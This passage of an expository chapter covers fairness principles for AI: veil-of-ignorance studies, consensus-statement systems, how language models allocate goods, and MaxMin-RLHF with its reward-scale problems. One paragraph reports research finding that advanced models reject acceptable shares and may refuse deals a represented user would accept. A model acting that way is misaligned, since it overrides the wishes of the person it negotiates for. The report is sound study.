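A society might want to choose a general principle for its AI systems rather than decide case by case. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested such a choice in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. After the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension test, 2,101 remained.

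Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to people's harvests. The participant chose the assistant's principle, which was either to "collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" at the start of the round or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping people in the dense fields. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards. Rawls would expect people behind the veil to favour the worst-off, while Harsanyi would expect them to favour the larger total.

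| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels for the principles | No significant effect |

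With an odds ratio of 2.6, if half of an informed group chose the principle that puts the worst-off first, about 72% of a comparable group behind the veil would choose it. The two large studies give the best idea of the effect's size, since the estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise.

In study 5 the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and let participants judge from bar charts of the harvests. The veil no longer had a significant effect (*p* = 0.21). Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need words to reason morally about a principle. Another possible explanation is that participants who read the descriptions were partly choosing between the descriptions themselves, because "most disadvantaged" has a moral appeal that "as many trees as possible" lacks. The study was also small and may have missed an effect as modest as those in studies 2 and 3.

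After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose from that choice, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen the larger total and would now lose from that choice, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

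Weidinger and colleagues take this to support Rawls's idea that people will stand by what they choose behind the veil. But the two groups differed from the start. Control participants in sparse fields knew they would earn more if the disadvantaged were helped, so some probably chose that for the money and switched when it no longer benefited them. The veil may have filtered out such people without making anyone more committed to their choice.

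The researchers also asked participants to explain their choice. In study 1, mentions of fairness or equality in these explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the decision fair. The risk questionnaire was not tied to the choice in this way.

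Asking people about inequality and personal risk separately gives better evidence that their concern for fairness is more than caution. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants judged gambles that affected their own lives and gambles that affected a whole society. When gambles involving death were excluded, 73% disliked inequality in society more than risk to themselves. If people treated inequality simply as a risk of ending up badly off, they would dislike both equally.

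In the harvesting studies, the veil made people more likely to favour the worst-off, while in the drink study it seemed to make them more likely to favour the largest total. The comparison groups explain much of this difference. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew what they stood to gain, so the veil removed a selfish motive. Gates and colleagues compared people behind the veil with a manager who gained nothing either way, so their veil added a personal stake. Some of their participants then treated the choice as a gamble, and one wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy". An AI with no stake of its own is arguably more like the impartial manager.

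The principle in the harvesting studies was also looser than maximin. In study 3 the assistant mainly helped the two poorer positions out of four, and no participant had to decide whether a tiny gain for the poorest justified a huge loss for others. Participants had only two options, so someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum and then the largest total had to pick whichever was closer to that view. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey found in 1987 that people behind a veil of ignorance preferred this kind of mixture, the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixtures for AI.

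### Writing statements that a group can accept

In both experiments, people chose between rules or outcomes that the researchers had described with numbers. In a third experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built the rules into a working AI system and asked the people affected to judge the results. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters to write statements on political topics, such as whether to lower speed limits, that small groups in the United Kingdom might agree on.

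Four or five people each wrote a short opinion. The language model read the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, based on what that person had written. Finally, a welfare function combined the predictions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into one score, and the system showed the group the candidate with the highest score:

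$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number α sets how much inequality counts. At 0 the score is the average, which gives the sum rule. As α grows, the lowest prediction matters more, and in the limit it alone decides, which gives a Rawlsian ranking. (At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the score is the geometric mean.)

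Suppose one statement has predicted agreement of 6, 6, 6 and 2, and another has 4 from everyone. The averages are 5 and 4, so under the sum rule the group sees the first statement. The Rawlsian ranking is based on the lowest scores, 2 and 4, so the second statement ranks higher. The two statements tie when α is 2, and the second ranks higher at any larger α.

With the sum rule, the system's statements drew more agreement than those of the same language model without the ranking step, both on average and from the person who liked the statement least. When a group's members began on different sides of a question, everyone at least mildly agreed with a statement 41% of the time.

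The researchers then compared the sum rule, the geometric mean and the Rawlsian ranking directly. None of them reliably produced statements that did better by its own standard than the others did. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, the sum rule's choices had higher minimum agreement than the Rawlsian ones, even though the Rawlsian ranking is meant to maximize minimum agreement.

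Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules tend to pick similar candidates because statements with a high average already take account of dissenters. That is plausible, since one language model drafted all 16 candidates with the aim of finding agreement. But prediction error is another possible cause, and it would make the Rawlsian ranking unreliable even when the rules disagree. The minimum depends on a single prediction, so one error can change the choice, whereas errors partly cancel in an average.

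The other problem is that the researchers assumed scores were comparable between people, but trained the reward model on which of two statements the *same* person rated higher. These comparisons do not reveal utility levels, so they provide little evidence about who agrees least with a statement, and a Rawlsian ranking depends on that information.

The null result shows only that changing the formula does not guarantee a different outcome for the worst-off person. In this experiment, whose opinions were included mattered more than how the system combined them. When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the language model, those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale.

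In a 2024 follow-up in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues replaced the welfare function with a voting method. Their system, the Habermas Machine, predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements and combines those rankings. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Using rankings avoids comparing one person's level of agreement with another's, but it also means the study does not settle whether a Rawlsian ranking would work with better data.

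### What language models choose

Language models already advise people on how to divide things, so the allocations they recommend matter even if nobody has programmed a welfare function into them. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models problems that earlier researchers had put to people, and asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest allocation.

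In one problem, three people can have 45 each, or 48, 60 and 52. The second allocation is better for everyone and has the higher minimum, so maximin picks it. Yet 33% of the human participants chose perfect equality, which was their most common answer. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. The models were still not following maximin, because across the problems they more often sought allocations in which nobody would prefer another person's share, and they gave the worst-off priority mainly to choose among those.

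The same models could make opposite choices when the format changed. Given a short menu of allocations, GPT-4o chose perfect equality more than 60% of the time in every problem tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did so too. But Hosseini and Khanna found that models composing their own answers tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most, which seldom leads to equality. Much of what looks like a moral preference may therefore come from how a model searches for an answer. These models are now old, but newer ones are also sensitive to format.

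Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, made 20 models distribute paid-style tasks among 12 weaker language models over a long series of rounds. Giving every task to the strongest recipients was efficient, while spreading tasks out was fairer. The researchers multiplied a measure of equality by the return on the cost of the work:

| Allocator | Equality (1 is perfect) | Efficiency | Combined score |
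|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Fixed rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards the sum rule, and more so when a limit on output length leaves less room for reasoning. But the models may simply have allocated tasks poorly. GPT-5-High accepted far more inequality than the first fixed rule did but was only slightly more efficient, and a model following the sum rule would have come much closer to 122. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and the first fixed rule, which is close to maximin over the number of tasks received, scored higher than all 20.

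More recent models can also be too strict about fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, that they were one of four pirates sharing treasure, asked whether their own share was acceptable, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. When a share met only a weakened standard of fairness, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. Most models also never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though many people did.

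Han and colleagues warn that this strictness may lead a model negotiating for someone to reject a deal that person would have accepted, leaving everyone with nothing. This can happen because indivisible goods often cannot be allocated in a perfectly fair way. Unlike the deadlock over the reservoir, this kind can occur even when everyone would gain from a deal.

### From people's choices to an AI's target

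These experiments give designers some support for putting extra weight on the worst-off. Many people give the worst-off extra weight when they have nothing to gain themselves, and a fair number still do when they would lose by it. Many users probably don't simply want the largest total.

The evidence for strict maximin is much weaker, because the results fit a sharply curved prioritarian rule or a guaranteed floor about as well. Those rules differ from maximin only when a small gain for one person requires large losses for others. The drink study avoided such cases, and the harvesting studies did not isolate them. The groups were also tiny, and no participant had to say whether one objector among a thousand should be able to stop an AI from acting. Every drink gave both guests something, so participants never had to weigh a benefit to one person against real harm to another.

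Larger experiments could fill these gaps, but showing that a rule is popular would not justify it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence about people's choices can inform the moral question without settling it. Adopting maximin because most participants favour it also raises a further difficulty. It lets a majority choose the principle, and a majority can overrule the worst-off person, whom maximin is meant to protect.

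*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests language models as a different source of guidance. A wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy, whereas a language model has no fixed material position and might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser. But Rawls also required his parties to reason consistently from general facts, and a model that rejects equality when it writes an answer but selects it from a menu does not yet do that. Training on human judgements does not easily fix this. When Han and colleagues tried it on two models, one improved mainly by copying the most common human answer, which leaves out the disagreement that an AI serving many people has to deal with.

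## MaxMin-RLHF: training a language model for its worst-off group

Ordinary preference training tends to hide disagreement, because developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a separate reward model to each group of people, then trains the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. Each group counts as one stakeholder. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls this method the de facto framework for making preference training fair across groups.

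### RLHF in three steps

RLHF begins with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on good examples of the task, such as helpful replies to questions. This gives the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the second step, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to predict their choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

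$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt. A gap of 0 means people are evenly split, a gap of 1 means 73% of choices favour the first answer, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

In the third step, developers train the language model to give answers with high rewards, but penalise it for departing from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

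The KL divergence is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that rises steeply with the answer's reward, and *Z* rescales the results so they add up to 1.

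### Where the averaging happens

Suppose that 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers one answer to another 90% of the time, and 20% come from a group that prefers it only 10% of the time. The first answer then wins 74% of the pooled comparisons. More generally, if group *u* supplies a share η(*u*) of the data, a single reward model learns to reproduce the average

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u) \, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

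In the example, the pooled data put the first answer 1.05 ahead. The larger group's comparisons alone would put it 2.2 ahead and the smaller group's 2.2 behind, so including the smaller group narrows the gap. But the narrowing has almost no effect after the third step. If the reference model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer about 35,000 times as often as the second.

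This averaging combines choices rather than utilities, so it differs from the sum rule. Suppose the larger group prefers the first answer 70% of the time, while the smaller group prefers it only 1% of the time. The first answer wins 56% of the pooled comparisons and receives the higher reward. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer's utility is 0.85 higher than the second's for the larger group and 4.6 lower for the smaller group. The average difference is −0.24, so the sum rule would pick the second answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that with more than two answers, unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the reward ranks each answer by its Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

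The shares η(*u*) also depend on whom the developer hires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

### How much a group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the ordinary RLHF model with one trained for a single group. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group *u*'s expected reward from model π, minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, and let $\pi_u$ be the model that makes this as high as possible. The group's alignment gap is

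$$\text{Align-Gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$$

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gap:

$$\text{Align-Gap}_u \;\ge\; C\,\epsilon\,\bigl(1-\eta(u)\bigr), \qquad \text{where } C = \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | How distinctive the group's preferences are |
| $\eta(u)$ | The group's share of the feedback |
| $\beta$ | The strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model |
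| $D$ | The largest size of the features that describe an answer |
| $\lambda_\psi$ | The smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is low if the features hardly vary in some direction |
| $L_\pi$ | A limit on how fast log-probabilities change with probabilities |

A group loses more if its preferences are unusual or its share is small. A strong penalty lowers the bound because every trained model then stays close to the reference model.

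ε is the distance between the group's preferences and those of some other group *j*, minus the largest distance between *j* and any remaining group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. For the pair of answers where one group prefers the first 90% of the time and the other group 10%, ε is 0.8. If the groups are split 80/20 in size, ε(1 − η) is 0.64 for the smaller group and 0.16 for the larger one.

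The published proof shows that the gap is at least proportional to the square of a distance between reward models, but then mistakenly inserts ε(1 − η) without squaring it. The corrected factors are 0.41 and 0.03, so the bound is weaker, but it still depends on the same two causes. The proof also drops the rescaling term *Z* when it converts rewards into probabilities. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what widens the gap than for calculating the gap's size.

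The bound also depends on how we draw the groups. Suppose a majority faces two small groups that share the same dissenting view. The two are equally far from the majority, so ε is 0 and the theorem does not guarantee a gap for either. If we merge them into one group, ε rises to its full value, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But no single model can be ideal for two groups that want different answers, so maximin training can only change how the groups share the loss.

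### Finding the groups and training for the lowest

Developers often don't know which annotators have similar preferences, so the method groups them using expectation-maximisation. The algorithm alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable and refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has made three comparisons. One reward model assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the answers this person chose, which multiply to 0.336. Another assigned them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The annotator joins the first model's cluster because its product is higher, and the process repeats until it converges.

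The developer chooses the number of clusters in advance. With two clusters, the method still assigns someone who disagrees with both to one of them, and that person's utility counts only as part of the cluster's reward. With many clusters, each reward model has little data to learn from. The method protects the worst-off cluster, which may not contain the worst-off person.

Once the reward models are ready, the language model's target is

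$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each training step, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward from the current model and finds the group with the lowest. It then updates the model to raise that group's reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes the model in small steps. If another group then has the lowest expected reward, the next update is for that group instead.

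Each group's expected reward is an average over prompts, so good answers to some questions can offset bad answers to others. Averaging avoids the mistake of the stipend committee, which considered one round at a time. But it can also hide bad answers to the few questions a group cares about most, unless the group's reward model gives those questions large rewards.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) show in *MPO* that the optimal maximin model is the same as an ordinary RLHF model trained on some weighted average of the groups' rewards, with weights adding up to 1. One reward function is therefore enough, provided that its weights come from the maximin calculation and not from the number of people in each group.

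### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. They created two artificial groups, one that supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and one that supplied the other 20% and preferred short reviews. Training with a single reward model made the reviews very positive but longer than the smaller group wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short.

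This was an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups. The larger group was roughly indifferent to length and the smaller group to sentiment, so serving one group did very little harm to the other.

Averaging does not fully explain why the single reward model failed here. If two reviews differ only in length, the larger group splits evenly and the smaller group chooses the shorter one. The shorter review then wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, so a well-fitted reward model should still favour it. Perhaps longer reviews left more room for praise. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, training with a single reward failed on positive sentiment instead.

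The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-line instruction for each group. For example, one group was told to prefer answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and another to prefer answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers varied the ratio of the primary-school group to the PhD group and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

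| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so at 10:1 the reward model did worse than chance on the smaller group. Three quarters of the drop in accuracy had already happened at 2:1. A developer might easily miss the drop, because overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1.

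The researchers then trained language models and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, from each group's point of view. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In each pair of groups, the first outnumbered the second 10 to 1.

| What the group wants | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a primary-school pupil | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
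| Clear only to a PhD student | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| Concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| Full background information | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Friendly and funny | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

Compared with the single reward at 10:1, MaxMin raised the smaller groups' win rates by about 12 points on average and did not lower the larger groups'. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and a 10-point difference on one dataset could easily be luck. The same pattern appears in all three datasets, which makes luck less likely, but all three used the same 50 prompts.

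The comparison at 10:1 also overstates the method's advantage. The researchers describe fitting MaxMin's two reward models on an even split of users, so the single model trained at 1:1 is a fairer baseline. MaxMin's advantage over that model is only about 3 points on average. Balancing the data accounts for about 7.5 of the 12 points that the smaller groups gained. A developer who already knows the groups could balance the data without maximin, by giving each group's comparisons the same total weight. Mukherjee and colleagues later found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority of about 20% to work well.

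The experiment also used only two groups. Clustering worked perfectly after four rounds, but the researchers had told the algorithm how many groups to look for. Each simulated user followed one of two opposite instructions, whereas real people differ in many overlapping ways. *APPA* (2026) tests a minimum-group rule on survey answers from many countries and American demographic groups.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods across three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor) instead of across groups of people. The table gives each model's lowest win rate across the three, first with a weak penalty for diverging from the reference model and then with a strong one.

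| Model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness alone | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Equal mixture of three specialised models | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' own maximin method | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF aims to raise the lowest score, but an equal-weight mixture did at least as well. With the strong penalty, even the model trained only for helpfulness had a higher minimum than MaxMin-RLHF. The test does not isolate the effect of the maximin rule, because MaxMin-RLHF used other developers' reward models, while the specialised models learned directly from the comparisons. But it supports the same lesson as Bakker and colleagues' experiment with group statements, that prioritising the lowest score cannot help much if the scores are poor measures of what people want.

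### The missing zero

Even with unlimited data, the rewards would lack the shared zero that maximin needs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding a constant to all of them leaves the predicted choices unchanged. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that rewards for different prompts therefore need not share a scale.

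*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) includes a proof that, in ordinary RLHF, shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged. But a minimum over groups compares their rewards, so shifting one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst-off.

Suppose there are two possible answers, X and Y, ignoring the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple. Group A's reward is 2 for X and 0 for Y, and group B's is 0 for X and 1 for Y. If the model gives X with probability *p*, group A's expected reward is 2*p* and group B's is 1 − *p*. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/3. Now suppose we add a constant to both of group B's rewards.

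| Constant added to B | B's reward for X | B's reward for Y | Chance that the model gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In every row, group A prefers X in 88% of comparisons and group B prefers Y in 73%. All rows therefore fit the preference data equally well, yet the trained model ranges from always giving B's favourite to always giving A's. MaxMin-RLHF's published algorithm compares the groups' expected rewards directly, so its result depends partly on constants that nobody observed.

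Wang and colleagues explain that if one group's rewards are lower than everyone else's for every answer, the model will largely ignore the other groups. Developers therefore normalise the rewards first, which they can do by several methods. The next table applies three of these methods to groups A and B, with a reference model that gives X and Y equally often.

| What counts as 0 for each group | A's rewards (X, Y) | B's rewards (X, Y) | Chance of X |
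|---|---|---|---|
| Its worst answer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| Its average under the reference model | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Its best answer | 0, −2 | −1, 0 | 2/3 |

According to Wang and colleagues, some earlier methods subtract the reward of the worst answer. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, assume that all the reward functions have the same average under a chosen base model. Wang and colleagues' own method subtracts roughly the reward a group could get from a model trained for it alone, which is close to the reward of its best answer when the penalty is weak.

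These choices are as much moral as technical. Group A has more at stake, since the gap between its two answers is twice as large. If we count gains from the worst answer, A needs less probability than B to gain the same amount, so the model favours B. If we count losses from the best answer, A has more to lose, so the model favours A. The worst answer is also an unreliable reference point, because a language model can produce endless kinds of nonsense and the worst answer found depends on which ones the developer samples.

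Asking people for ratings instead of comparisons does not supply a common zero either. *PEBS* (2026) describes how some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline, so two people who both rate an answer 60 may not be equally satisfied with it.

The size of the gaps is uncertain too. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a large gap when people choose consistently, so a group of careful annotators may appear to care more than a group that clicks quickly, even if both would gain equally from a better answer.

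### The reference model as inaction

Subtracting each group's average reward under the reference model turns rewards into gains from a baseline, as in the reservoir example. Leaving the reference model unchanged is then equivalent to keeping the old water schedule, and the same deadlock can occur.

Suppose two groups have exactly opposite rewards, *r* and −*r*, each averaging 0 under the reference model. For any model π, the lower expected reward is $-\left|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\right|$, which is never above 0. A model's score is this value minus a penalty for differing from the reference model. The reference model scores 0, because both groups' expected rewards are 0 and it has no penalty. Every other model has a positive penalty, so it scores below 0. The best result of training is therefore the unchanged reference model, however weak the penalty is.

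This still holds if one group's rewards are a larger negative multiple of the other's, or if we add groups whose rewards also average 0 under the reference model.

Complete deadlock requires more exact opposition here than it did for the farmers. Inaction was optimal for them if some weighting of the farmers made every schedule's total gain 0 or less. In this case the weighted total must average 0 under the reference model, so if no answer has a positive total, every answer's total must be exactly 0. Any departure from this gives the model some room to improve, though a strong penalty may keep the change small.

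Real groups usually agree about something. Suppose both value accuracy, but one wants simple language and the other wants technical language. We can write their rewards as *q* + *d* and *q* − *d*, where *q* is the quality they agree on and *d* is the feature they dispute. The lower expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] - \left|\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]\right|$$

If training for quality alone leaves the average of *d* at 0, the result is also the best maximin solution. The model becomes more accurate but keeps the reference model's balance between simple and technical language. This may be why both groups in the Tulu2-7B experiment could prefer the trained model to the original despite having opposite instructions. The reward model's accuracy at 1:1 also fits this explanation. If both groups judged the same pairs, accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704 are possible only if the groups agreed on at least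 37% of the pairs.

A group's loss on one prompt can also be offset by its gain on another. Suppose two questions are equally common and the groups disagree about both. Group A would gain or lose 2 on the first question and 1 on the second, while group B would gain or lose 1 on the first and 2 on the second. If the model sides with A on the first and B on the second, each group gains 0.5 on average. A rule that required every answer to be acceptable to both groups would block this compromise.

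Counting each group's average under the reference model as 0 treats the lean that the developer happened to start with as fair. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) gives an example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. Suppose one group prefers the left-leaning answer and another prefers the neutral one equally strongly. With 0 set at each group's average, the maximin model keeps the 90/10 split. If 0 is instead halfway between the two answers, the second group starts out worse off even though no one's preferences have changed, and with β at 0.1 the model moves to an even split.

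The deadlock also depends on giving everyone the same model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type gets a utility of 1 from a different answer and 0 from the other. Any shared policy gives an average utility of 1/2, but a system that can tell the types apart and answer them separately gives everyone 1. Separate answers work for the reading level of an explanation, but they can't settle a dispute in which one group objects to what the model tells the other, as when parents and teenagers disagree about what a chatbot should tell teenagers about drugs.

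## Later training methods: small groups and each group's own best outcome

MaxMin-RLHF can protect a group only as well as the group's reward model describes what its members want. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, and the minority's scores fell. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the comparisons. Later methods either improve the estimates for small groups or change the training target. Some of these targets compare each group's outcome with the best that group could have had, and others guarantee each group a minimum.

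### Learning about a small group from everyone else

MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model to only one group's comparisons. If group *u* supplies $N_u$ comparisons, the error bound on its reward model shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. Out of 10,000 comparisons, a 20% minority supplies 2,000 and a 5% minority supplies 500, so the bound is twice as large for the smaller group. The bound depends on the number of comparisons a group supplies rather than its share of the dataset. A 5% minority in a dataset of a million comparisons supplies 50,000, so the 20% threshold probably reflects the size of this experiment more than a general rule.

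Mukherjee and colleagues' own method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have some tastes in common. A reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and MaxMin-RLHF learns a full set of weights $\theta_u$ for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

The columns of *B* are a few shared traits, such as a liking for correct answers, and $w_u$ gives the weight group *u* puts on each. Everyone's comparisons help estimate *B*. If an answer has a thousand features and there are 16 traits, the small group's comparisons have to determine 16 numbers instead of a thousand. The final step is still maximin over the groups, with a deduction for uncertainty in the rewards.

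The published error bound for every group, however small, shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. This is too optimistic, because $w_u$ could not be determined for a group that supplied no comparisons. How a group mixes the traits can be learned only from its own data, even though other people's data can reveal which traits exist.

In one test, the researchers trained a small mathematics model on school word problems. The simulated majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness. The table shows how often the minority preferred each model's answers to those of a maximin model trained on the true rewards.

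| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20% is the difference of 20.4 percentage points in the second row. That row is odd because MaxMin-RLHF did much better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so chance differences between training runs may be large. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep-RLHF, perhaps because the minority then had enough data for its own reward model and the shared traits only pulled that model towards the majority. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share tested, by 0.8 to 7.5 points. It looks most useful for groups with very little data.

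Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a way to recognise the worst-off group. According to their lemma, the group with the lowest reward under maximin training is the one whose ideal model, trained for that group alone, has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly across possible answers. Such a group has weak preferences, so even its ideal model gives a wide range of answers.

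Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives two answers equally often. A group with rewards of 2 and 0 would get its favourite 88% of the time from its ideal model, and a group with rewards of 1 and 0 would get its favourite 73% of the time. The second group has the higher entropy, so according to the lemma it is worst off. Adding 5 to both of its rewards leaves its ideal model unchanged, but the rewards become 6 and 5, so every answer now leaves it better off than the first group. The lemma can therefore hold only if something fixes the constant in each group's rewards, and comparisons do not fix it. The paper's estimate of how many comparisons maximin training needs relies on the lemma, so it has the same weakness.

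### Minimising the largest training loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the missing constant by working without a reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the formula for the best RLHF model. If the best model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then those factors reveal how far apart two answers' rewards are. Write $m(y)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer *y*. For two answers to the same prompt,

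$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta \log \frac{m(y_1)}{m(y_2)}$$

Any constant added to both rewards cancels from this difference. A developer can therefore train the language model directly to predict which answer people chose. The loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model's implied rewards assign to the actual choice. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 2.30 if it is 10%.

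Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons. The group-robust version adds the name of the group to each prompt and minimises the largest group's average loss:

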